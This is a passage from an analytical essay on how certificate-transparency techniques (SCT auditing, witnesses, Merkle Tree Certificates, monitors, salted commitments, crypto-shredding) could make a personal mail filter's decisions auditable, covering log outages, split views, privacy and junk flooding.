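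Google first tried to take down one of the frozen lists, but many developers reported that this broke their apps. To keep old apps working, it decided to add two "mimic" logs to the lists. These logs record nothing, and Google has published their private keys. Apps that haven't been updated will still reject certificates without receipts, but anyone can now make a receipt that passes. Google says these apps get none of the security benefit. To warn developers it couldn't contact, it planned deliberate failures of up to four hours between July and November 2026.

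Chrome and Firefox avoid this problem with an expiry date. Chrome stops requiring receipts if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs, and Firefox does the same when its log data is ten weeks old. Google explains that the limit lets new logs come into use within a known time, because no browser will still be rejecting their receipts because of an old list. The drawback is that a browser that hasn't been updated for that long accepts unlogged certificates.

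The maintainer of a display client has to make the same choice for people who never update their software. An old client that keeps refusing will eventually block all of the user's mail. If it stops refusing, someone who can hold back its updates for ten weeks can switch off the display condition. Stopping is probably better for mail, provided the client tells the user that it no longer checks the log. That notice matters most when the filter's operator also distributes the updates.

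### When a receipt is only a promise

An SCT is only a promise that the log will add a certificate, and many logs have up to 24 hours to do so, a limit known as the maximum merge delay. Keeler considers this convenient for a browser, because Firefox can skip the complicated Merkle tree work and treat each SCT as one more signature on the certificate. When Firefox began to require SCTs in 2025, it did not check whether logs added the certificates as promised, and Keeler left that check for future work.

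The display condition inherits the weakness if it relies on signed promises. The operator could arrange for the log to sign a receipt for the rewritten campaign letter and then leave the letter out. The client would find a valid receipt and show the letter. Its check guarantees only

*Shown* ⊆ *Promised*

and the promised items are all in the log only if the log is honest and working properly.

Logs do sometimes miss the promised deadline for adding entries, in some cases just because they are overloaded. In October 2024, Ayer (2024) reported in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* that a log run by the company Sectigo was taking about 28 hours to add entries. The same log had trouble keeping up again a few months later, and Katerbarg (2025) explained in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* that Sectigo would rather limit how many certificates it accepted than risk missing the deadline. A certificate authority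 that is turned away can use another log, but a filter with only one log would have to delay the user's mail.

Chrome does check some promises, through a process called SCT auditing. The obvious method would be for the browser to ask each log for an inclusion proof. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, rejected that because it would tell the logs which sites people visit. By default, Chrome works like this instead:

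1. It selects a small random share of connections and picks one SCT from each.
2. It compares the SCT with a stored list of about 1,000 common ones, and stops if it finds a match.
3. Otherwise it asks Google about the SCT in a form that several certificates share, so that Google cannot be sure which one the user received.
4. If Google doesn't know the SCT but should, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the name of the site.

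For users who choose enhanced protection, Chrome skips the masked question and uploads the details of every connection it selects. Users who turn off Safe Browsing take no part in auditing.

Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*) that the share was one connection in 10,000, and that a browser with the default settings will never upload more than three reports. Lehmkuhl then pointed out that the masking is weaker than Google had calculated. Most people visit the same popular sites, so Google could usually narrow the answer down to two candidates. Chrome's Joe DeBlasio accepted the criticism but considered the loss of privacy small because the browser asks so rarely.

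Auditing at this rate works well for faults that affect many people, and it did detect the late entries that Ayer reported, but it is unlikely to detect an attack on one person. Suppose an attacker has a false certificate and all its log receipts are false too. If the attacker uses it once against each of 300,000 people, roughly the number in the DigiNotar attack, Chrome would select about 30 of the connections for auditing. If the attacker uses it once against one journalist, the chance that Chrome selects that connection is 0.01 percent. An attacker who controls the victim's network can also block the report, as Stark and Thompson acknowledge. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system was not an effective tool against targeted attacks.

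A personal filter is easier to audit. Its client could download all the day's entries for its user, about 2,000 on the example day, and compare them with every receipt it had accepted. Because the client would not ask about particular items, the log's operator would not learn which ones the user had opened. If an entry were missing after the deadline, the client would have the log's signed promise to include it. The user would still have read the rewritten letter up to a day before finding out.

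Newer certificate logs shorten that wait. Apple limits their merge delay to one minute, and Chrome has a similar limit. In the discussion under *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025), a Cloudflare engineer observed that the design encourages logs to have no delay at all, because the receipt is supposed to include the entry's position in the log. One developer who replied to Keeler had written a log that adds each certificate to the tree before it signs the receipt. *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2024) gives another reason to prefer a short delay, which is that it limits the damage if a log suddenly stops publishing.

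### One log, two versions

Even an inclusion proof does not rule out a split view. The operator could show the patient's client an accurate entry for the shortened clinic letter and show the auditor a version of the log without it. Witnesses make this harder, but how much harder depends on how many of their signatures the client requires.

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and the client requires signatures from any *k* of them. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting versions, while a dishonest one will sign both. If *f* of the witnesses are dishonest, the two versions can collect at most *n* + *f* signatures between them. The operator needs 2*k*, so the trick requires

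*f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*.

If the client accepts any three of five witnesses, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two versions signed. The operator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness supplies the third signature for both. If the client requires four of the five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. The stricter rule is somewhat less reliable, because the client can't collect four signatures when two or more witnesses are down. If each witness is available 99 percent of the time and fails independently, that would happen for about 42 minutes a month.

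If the client accepts a single signature from any of three witnesses, the operator can get two versions of the log signed without a dishonest witness. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Merkle Tree Certificates* and advise monitors to compare the summaries from every witness that any browser accepts. An auditor of a filter log could do the same and would then find the two versions even if enough witnesses had signed each of them, though perhaps not before the user had read something.

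### Proof inside the certificate

Merkle Tree Certificates, which Benjamin and colleagues specify, would let browsers check that a certificate is logged without contacting anyone. The design was originally meant to keep certificates small. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures that websites use today, and the replacements are much bigger. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, while today's signatures take as few as 64. A certificate with two SCTs would need three of the new signatures, or 7,260 bytes.

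At present an authority signs a certificate or precertificate first and logs it afterwards. The new design reverses the order:

1. The authority checks who controls the domain and adds an entry with the certificate's details to its own log.
2. It signs a summary of the log, which commits it to every entry.
3. It sends the new state of the log to cosigners, outside parties that check that the log has only grown. Some of them, called mirrors, also keep a full copy.
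4. It assembles the certificate from the details, an inclusion proof, its own signature on the tree and the cosigners' signatures.
5. The browser hashes the details, follows the proof up the tree and verifies that the right parties signed the result.

A shorter version of the certificate has no signatures. Browsers receive hashes of recent trees in the background, perhaps once an hour, and the certificate only needs to contain a proof that it belongs to one of those trees. In a filter, this version would suit a weekly newsletter better than an urgent letter, which cannot wait for the next hash.

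Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) concludes that no authority could issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. Benjamin and colleagues make the more careful claim that either browsers will reject a certificate or monitors will be able to see it, which is the certificate version of the display condition. The difference matters because an authority could log an entry and then refuse to show it to anyone, perhaps by pretending that the server is down.

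A witness does not prevent this, because it can confirm without reading the entries that the log has only grown. If browsers require a mirror's signature, the authority has to give the mirror the entry before the certificate will work. If they don't, monitors can at least see that an entry exists, for example entry 412, and that nobody can read it. Browsers can then block certificate 412 without knowing what it contains.

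For a filter, the most useful part of this design is that an authority may run its own log. A filter's operator could do the same if the client required signatures from independent mirrors. There would then be no need to find an outside company willing to run a log for every filter, although someone would still have to run the mirrors, which would hold copies of entries made up mostly of hashes. A mirror may take longer to sign than a witness, so a client that required a mirror's signature might not be able to show live chat promptly. Like the simpler display condition, the design does not address drops.

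No ordinary website depends on these certificates yet. In February 2026 Google was testing them with Cloudflare on real traffic, with a conventional certificate as a backup for each one. It planned to invite experienced log operators to start issuing them in early 2027 and to admit other authorities from the third quarter. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that, for a separate test programme, Chrome would require two signatures on a full certificate, one from the authority and one from a mirror. Draft 05 of the specification appeared in July 2026. According to the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, the working group had reached draft 08 by 1 November but had not finished.

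### Receipts for entries that a crash could erase

A log that is run honestly can also lose an entry after issuing a receipt for it. If the log signs the receipt while the entry is still in the computer's temporary memory, and the power fails before the entry reaches the disk, the log restarts without it. By then the user has read a letter that the log has no record of, despite the receipt.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) studies the problem for AI systems that apply a policy to each request and record the decision. The prototype signs a receipt that states whether the record was already durable when the log issued the receipt. Durable means that the computer had reported the record safely stored. A caller can either take a receipt marked "not durable" right away or wait for the disk.

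In a test with four requests at a time, waiting raised the median delay for a receipt more than a hundredfold, from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds. The number of records per second fell from about 27,000 to about 240. This hardly matters for an individual user, since 2,000 log entries a day at 16 milliseconds each would add only 32 seconds of waiting. At 240 entries a second, one machine could handle about 10,000 such users if their mail arrived evenly, but mail arrives unevenly, so the actual number would be lower.

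A display client should therefore accept only durable receipts. But "durable" here means stored on one machine, which could be destroyed in a fire or restored from an old backup. Beshane also notes that whoever holds the signing key could suppress records that the system has not yet sealed into a signed tree, or show different histories to different people. The prototype also stops altogether after a failed write, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. This protects the record, but under a strict display condition one failed disk would stop the user's mail.

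### The log that signed with the wrong key

SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) describes an instructive log failure. On 15 March 2023, Sectigo moved an earlier log in its Sabre series to new software and accidentally gave it the private key of a test log called Dodo. Sabre came back online at 16:30 UTC and signed everything with Dodo's key until 12:28 the next day.

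Sabre was otherwise working, and it accepted about 164,000 precertificates during those 20 hours. Any authority could have noticed the problem by checking the signature on a receipt against Sabre's public key. SSLMate found that at least 12 authorities, including Amazon, DigiCert and Microsoft, had not checked. They had sent Sabre 153,694 precertificates and presumably copied the useless receipts into the matching certificates, which browsers then rejected. Six authorities had only valid certificates, and SSLMate could not tell how the other 17 had behaved. The mistake was still occurring in May 2025, when GoDaddy (2025) had to revoke two certificates that contained a receipt with an invalid signature.

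Websites hosted by Cloudflare were unaffected, even when their certificates came from DigiCert. Cloudflare checks whether each certificate has enough valid receipts and, if not, submits the certificate to other logs. It then sends the extra receipts separately when a visitor connects.

A filter should likewise verify each receipt before it passes the message on, and have another log to fall back on. It has less time than Cloudflare, though, because a certificate can wait a few minutes before a site starts to use it, whereas a message may be urgent when it arrives.

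Repairing a log can also create an opportunity for fraud. Benjamin and colleagues consider an authority that loses part of its records and accidentally signs two conflicting versions of its log. Honest cosigners may then be unable to continue with either version, so the authority starts a new log under the next number. They recommend that browsers accept only a limited range of log numbers, because otherwise an authority could hide entries in log number 5,000, where no monitor would look. A filter's operator could hide entries in the same way, so the client should accept a new log only if the auditor also knows about it.

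### What to show when the log is down

Suppose the clinic writes at eight in the morning to say that it has moved the patient's operation forward to noon and that the patient must not eat. The log has been signing with the wrong key since the previous afternoon, as Sabre did. A client that refuses to display anything without a valid receipt will hide this message until after the operation was due to start. The rule is meant to protect the patient from unlogged changes, but here it does the same harm as a filter that drops the message.

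It also makes the log a tempting target. Someone who wants to stop a campaign from reaching voters on election day could take down one log instead of corrupting any filters. That would block the campaign's messages, and everyone else's, for every user whose client depended on that log. A filter's operator could also refuse to deliver awkward mail for a day and claim that the log was down.

Showing items with a warning gets the clinic's message through. But it also gives an operator a way to evade the rule, who could rewrite the campaign's letter, omit the receipt and claim that the log was down. The client can catch the simplest version of this by requesting a freshly signed summary from the log. If the log returns one, the client can reject the operator's claim. If the operator can actually take the log down, the client shows the altered letter, and the warning is the reader's only protection.

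Using several logs helps with ordinary faults. Chrome and Apple both expect logs to be available at least 99 percent of the time, as Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, and Apple's own rules set out. Ninety-nine percent still allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If each log just meets that standard and the logs fail independently, the choices compare like this:

| Receipts the client requires | Time per month when it can't show new items | Logs that must lie for an unlogged item to appear |
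|---|---|---|
| One, from the only log | 7.2 hours | 1 |
| Two, from both of two logs | 14.3 hours | 2 |
| One, from either of two logs | 4 minutes | 1 |
| Two, from any of three logs | 13 minutes | 2 |

Requiring any two of three logs is harder to cheat than relying on one, and it causes far less delay. The filter has to submit each entry to all three, or at least have the third ready when another fails. The delay calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because someone who can flood one log with traffic may be able to flood three. Logs that rent space from the same cloud company could also fail together by accident.

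The client therefore still needs a rule for the rare occasions when too few logs respond. A reasonable rule, which nobody seems to have tested, would let the filter keep choosing what to show but not alter anything. The client would get the original letter directly from the mail provider and mark it as unlogged, so the patient could read the clinic's message in time. An operator that had taken down the logs could not use the outage to display a rewritten letter, and a fraudster who had taken them down would still have to get past the filter.

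During a log outage, the client would keep its own list of everything it showed. Once the logs were back, the filter would have to log those items by a deadline, and the client could report any the filter left out. Letters the filter dropped during the outage would be harder to account for, because they wouldn't be on the client's list. Only the mail provider's record of arrivals could show whether the filter had logged them all.

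## Who would read the log, and what it would reveal

Even a complete log helps the patient only if somebody reads the entry for the clinic's dropped letter and recognizes that the filter made a mistake. But anyone who can read the log may find out who has been writing to the patient. A complete log requires its user's attention and reduces their privacy, so it may not be worth having.

### Who can recognise a fault

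A false certificate for a bank can look genuine to everyone except the bank, which knows what it ordered. Treitz points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) that whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the domain's owner knows. A company that monitors the logs for the bank can only report what it finds and let the bank decide.

With a filter, the necessary knowledge is spread over more people and programs:

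| Who | What they know | Faults they can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | What it sent, and when | A missing entry or false reason for its own item, if it may search the log |
| Mail provider or other carrier | What it handed to the filter | A missing entry for any of those items |
| User | What appeared on the screen | A logged drop that was a mistake |
| Display client | Every item it showed, with the receipt | A shown item with no entry |
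| Auditor with only the log | The logged decisions | Contradictions and suspicious patterns among them |
| Auditor who also has an independent arrival record | Everything on that record | Every missing entry, and the true drop rate |
| Witness | Successive summaries of the log | Removed or altered entries |

Only the patient knows whether they wanted the clinic's letter, so the clinic can't tell whether the filter blocked it by mistake or because the patient had told it to block the clinic's mail.

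If a log issues a receipt for a certificate but never adds the certificate, the browser has only the receipt and the monitor has only the log, so neither alone has evidence that anything is wrong. Treitz modelled this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. In the model, ordinary certificate logging can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate only if the log is honest. Checking receipts against the logs, as Chrome does for a few connections, can remove the need for an honest log. Comparing the logs' signed summaries is not enough, presumably because a certificate that the log never added is missing from every version of the log.

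### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A fault can also go unnoticed in a public log for a long time. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina submitted them to the public logs. The first public alarm in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

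Few companies were better placed to notice. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself, as well as a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. It admits to three failures:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It filtered its alerts too little, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to keep up by hand.
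- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Outsiders then sent Cloudflare two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, and its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. That day, Zhang (2025) pointed out in a public report, *Incident Report*, that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked those three less than 20 hours after the mailing-list message reached Cloudflare's team, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Cloudflare understood what had happened.

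Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and destroyed the secret keys, which Cloudflare could not verify. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices do not accept Fina's certificates by default, though Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use lookup services like 1.1.1.1 don't require log receipts. The certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina had not logged them.

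A filter's user is in a weaker position than Cloudflare. Checking 120 dropped items a day at five seconds each would take ten minutes, and most people would probably soon give up. Outsiders found Fina's certificates because anyone may read certificate logs, but a filter log has to be private, so outsiders couldn't help check it.

### How well monitors report what is in a log

Few domain owners read the logs themselves. According to Rosenberg, a certificate monitor has to handle 500,000 events an hour. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) observes that such barriers led to services that read the logs for many owners and notify each one only about its own certificates. Owners who rely on such a service need it to find all of their certificates.

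Researchers disagree with at least one operator about how well the services do this. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested five monitors and concluded that none could guarantee a complete set of certificates for a domain, and that even their combined results might be incomplete. Kimura (2023) asked in *Reliability of Monitors* whether anyone had a remedy. Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs one of the five monitors, rejected the finding in reply. He said the researchers had read only the first page of results that ran to several pages, and had counted certificates that browsers would not accept anyway. He also said they could not produce a single properly logged certificate that his service had missed.

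A later study partly supports him. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) queried six monitors about roughly 4,000 domains for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. The share that a monitor failed to return at some point ranged from 8.4 to 65.7 percent. Many of the missing certificates were only late, and SSLMate's monitor and crt.sh, a free search service run by Sectigo, eventually returned every certificate. But Entrust's monitor never returned 517,837, more than half. It cut off long lists at 5,000 results and treated capital and lowercase letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by mixing capitals into the site's name.

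Those results are more than six years old, and the monitors have since had to read much larger logs. In April 2025 a Cloudflare engineer wrote in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025) that the company's monitor was about 100 million entries behind and reading about 70 a second. At that rate, catching up would have taken more than 16 days even if the log had stopped growing. Sectigo wrote in *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) that crt.sh's servers were constantly overloaded and that some froze almost daily. Users in the discussion *Crt.sh not updating* said the service was three weeks behind, though it later mostly caught up.

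Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that put the same question to several monitors and report any differences. A filter's user has a simpler option, because one person's log is small enough for the user's own software to read in full, compare with the carriers' lists, and alert the user only when they don't match. Checking for missing entries would then take almost no effort, but somebody would still have to judge whether the logged drops were right.

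### What an arrival record gives away

A full arrival record lists everyone who tried to reach the user. It might include a cancer clinic, a divorce lawyer, a trade union and a debt collector, even if the user never opened or answered their messages. The user's mail provider already has this information, but a log could also expose it to auditors and anyone who keeps a copy. Kamimura warns that the times in a log can also reveal patterns of activity.

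Certificate logs offer little guidance because they have no mechanism for blanking out sensitive details, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs. Some certificates did appear with question marks in place of the sensitive parts of their domain names. Sun and colleagues tested 42,269 of these and found that if the question marks affected every name in a certificate, searching a monitor for the domain did not find the certificate. This made the owner's secret safer, but the owner could no longer use the monitor to check for false certificates with names hidden in this way.

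A filter log needs entries that strangers can't read but that the sender, the carrier and the user can still find. Plain hashes aren't enough, because anyone with the log can guess a message, hash it and look for a match. This works on some longer messages as well as on a "Yes" or "No". Suppose a hospital sends reminders that differ only in the department, the day and the time. With 40 departments, 250 working days and 32 appointment times a day, there are 320,000 possible reminders, and a laptop can hash all of them in about a second. Someone who obtained the log could then discover that the patient had an appointment in the cancer department. A complete email is harder to guess because its technical headers usually contain an unpredictable identifier, but the text shown on the screen doesn't include that identifier.

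Kamimura recognises this danger for logged requests to AI systems. The draft suggests controlling who may search the log, limiting how often they may search, and keeping entries for only a limited time. None of these measures helps once somebody has copied the log.

A salted commitment does. Instead of H(*x*), the filter logs

*C* = H(*r*, *x*)

where *x* is the letter and *r* is a random number, called a salt, with enough digits that nobody could try them all. Someone who has the log but not *r* can't test guesses. Someone who has both *r* and the letter can check *C* in an instant, and the filter can't later claim that *C* stood for a different letter. Two identical messages also get different commitments, so the filter can't use one entry to account for both.

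If the filter chooses *r*, it can give the clinic a wrong number, and the clinic's search will find nothing. It would be safer for the mail provider to choose *r* and send it to the filter, the display client and the clinic. The provider can also put *C* on its list of arrivals, so that the client can match the list with the log directly. The shortened text that the filter displays is often easier to guess than the original, so it needs its own salt.

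Salting the letter does not hide the sender, the time or the decision. To hide those, the filter has to encrypt the rest of the entry or keep the whole log private.

### Private logs with a public summary

A filter could adapt Rosenberg's design for web applications to keep private logs from being rewritten. In that design, each website has its own log, and a public tree contains one record per site, with the log's latest hash and number of entries. Witnesses check that each log only grows. The filter could similarly keep a private log for each user and publish only its latest hash and size under a random name. Rosenberg estimates that a tree with 100 million sites would take up 26 gigabytes, so one for 100 million users should be about as large.

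The operator could then not show the user and an auditor different logs, as long as both compared what they saw with the same public record. The user's client could also skip downloading when the log's size has not changed since the last check, because there are no new entries. The size reveals how much mail a person receives, but the filter could hide this by adding dummy entries up to a fixed daily number.

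Auditors can check a private log without seeing all of it. They could pick a random sample of entries after the operator publishes the summary, and the client could give them the salts and letters for only those entries. To look for political bias without reading any letters, they could ask volunteers' clients for totals, such as how many letters from each party the filter dropped. A total from only a few people can still reveal something about each of them. Totals can also hide the suppression of one person's mail. To investigate that, an auditor would need that person's permission to see their entries.

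### Deleting entries from an append-only log

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Nobody seems to have worked out how this would apply to a filter log, which has to keep its entries to be trustworthy. The discussion below is based on how such logs work, not on established law.

In the earlier log with four entries, the operator could not remove *e3*, the record of a dropped fundraising appeal, without the witnesses noticing. But it could delete the text of *e3* and keep its hash, *c*. Proofs for the other three entries would still verify, because they need only *c*. Unless the entry contained a salt, someone could still guess the text and check the guess against *c*. Everyone else with a copy of *e3* would also have to delete it.

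Encryption makes it unnecessary to track down the copies. The filter encrypts each entry with a separate key before logging it, and the log's hashes cover the encrypted version. Once everyone who holds an entry's key destroys it, all copies of that entry become unreadable, but the tree and its proofs stay the same. Kamimura recommends that systems support this method, known as crypto-shredding. With 32-byte keys, a user's 2,000 daily entries would need about 23 megabytes of keys a year. Anyone who has already decrypted an entry and saved the text can still read it, and courts or regulators might not accept destroying the key as erasure.

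Crypto-shredding can also destroy evidence. An operator that held the only keys could make the records of 30 dropped campaign letters unreadable and say that the user had asked for it. The user's client should therefore keep a copy of each key and sign a dated request for each deletion, which the operator adds to the log. The encrypted entries would still be counted, so an auditor could at least see that someone had made 30 of them unreadable on the same day.

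The user and the sender may also disagree about whether to erase records. For example, a former partner who sent the user threatening messages might ask for the records to be erased, while the user wants to keep them as evidence. The log's designer can make erasure possible, but a court or regulator may have to decide who is entitled to it.

The operator could routinely delete old entries by closing whole logs. Each certificate log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long, as Ayer explains, so its operator can shut it down once they have all expired. A filter could start a new log every month and delete each one after, say, a year. The operator should announce the dates well in advance. A participant in the discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that closing a log early sets off alarms in monitors even if they have missed nothing, which makes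 people less attentive to real alarms.

Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months in a basic system and five years or more in the strictest, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's advice to limit retention. A personal filter probably doesn't need five years. A patient will usually discover a missed appointment within weeks, but a campaign might need the records for some months after an election.

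### Burying a drop under junk

An operator who logs every drop can still make one of them very hard to find. On the example day, a complete log would contain 120 drops. If an ally of the operator sent the user 100,000 junk messages, the log would contain 100,120, and a reader who picked 100 at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the clinic's letter. Rosenberg describes a similar problem with websites. If a site published 100,000 new versions with every update, auditors would have to read them all and transparency would be useless, whereas eight versions would be manageable. Ordinary spam could have the same effect, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

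One possible defence is a rate limit. The filter could log the first 20 messages it drops from a sender each day in separate entries, and put the rest into one entry that gives only their number. But this hides what the rest contain, and a spammer with thousands of addresses would avoid a limit on each address. If the limit applied to a whole mail provider instead, the clinic's letter could be counted in the provider's total without getting its own entry.

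Grouping drops by reason keeps every entry but lets the user see a short list, such as "99,700 advertisements, 400 duplicates, 20 suspected frauds". The filter chooses the reasons, though, so it can put the clinic's letter among the advertisements, where nobody will look. It would be better for the client to group the drops, using information the filter doesn't control. For example, the client could list drops from people and organisations the user has written to before first. The clinic's letter would then probably be near the top, however much junk arrived that day, but a first letter from a new doctor would not.

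The third defence is to let each sender ask about its own items. The sender's software can do this automatically using its list of what it sent. Programmers who use the language Go face a similar task. The go command refuses to install a software package whose hash is not in a public log, but the package's author still has to check that log for malicious versions. *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026) introduces a tool meant to help authors do this "without the noise". A clinic's mail system could similarly raise an alarm only if a letter had no entry or the filter had dropped it.

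Sender queries make one sender's missing letters easy to find, but they don't reveal a pattern across many senders unless those senders share their results. The queries also show the operator which senders check. If one campaign never asks about its letters, the operator knows it can drop them with little risk. Senders could avoid this by having their software automatically send a query for every letter.

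A more serious problem is that fraudsters could ask too. Someone could send 100 versions of a fraudulent message, find out which ones the filter let through, and use the best of them on other people. A stalker could learn whether a message had reached the victim's screen. The log could therefore show most senders only that the filter had recorded an outcome, not what the outcome was. Senders could still catch a missing entry, but the clinic would not learn that the filter had mistaken its letter for fraud, so it would not know to phone the patient. The client could let the user choose a few trusted senders, such as a clinic or a bank, that may see what happened to their letters.
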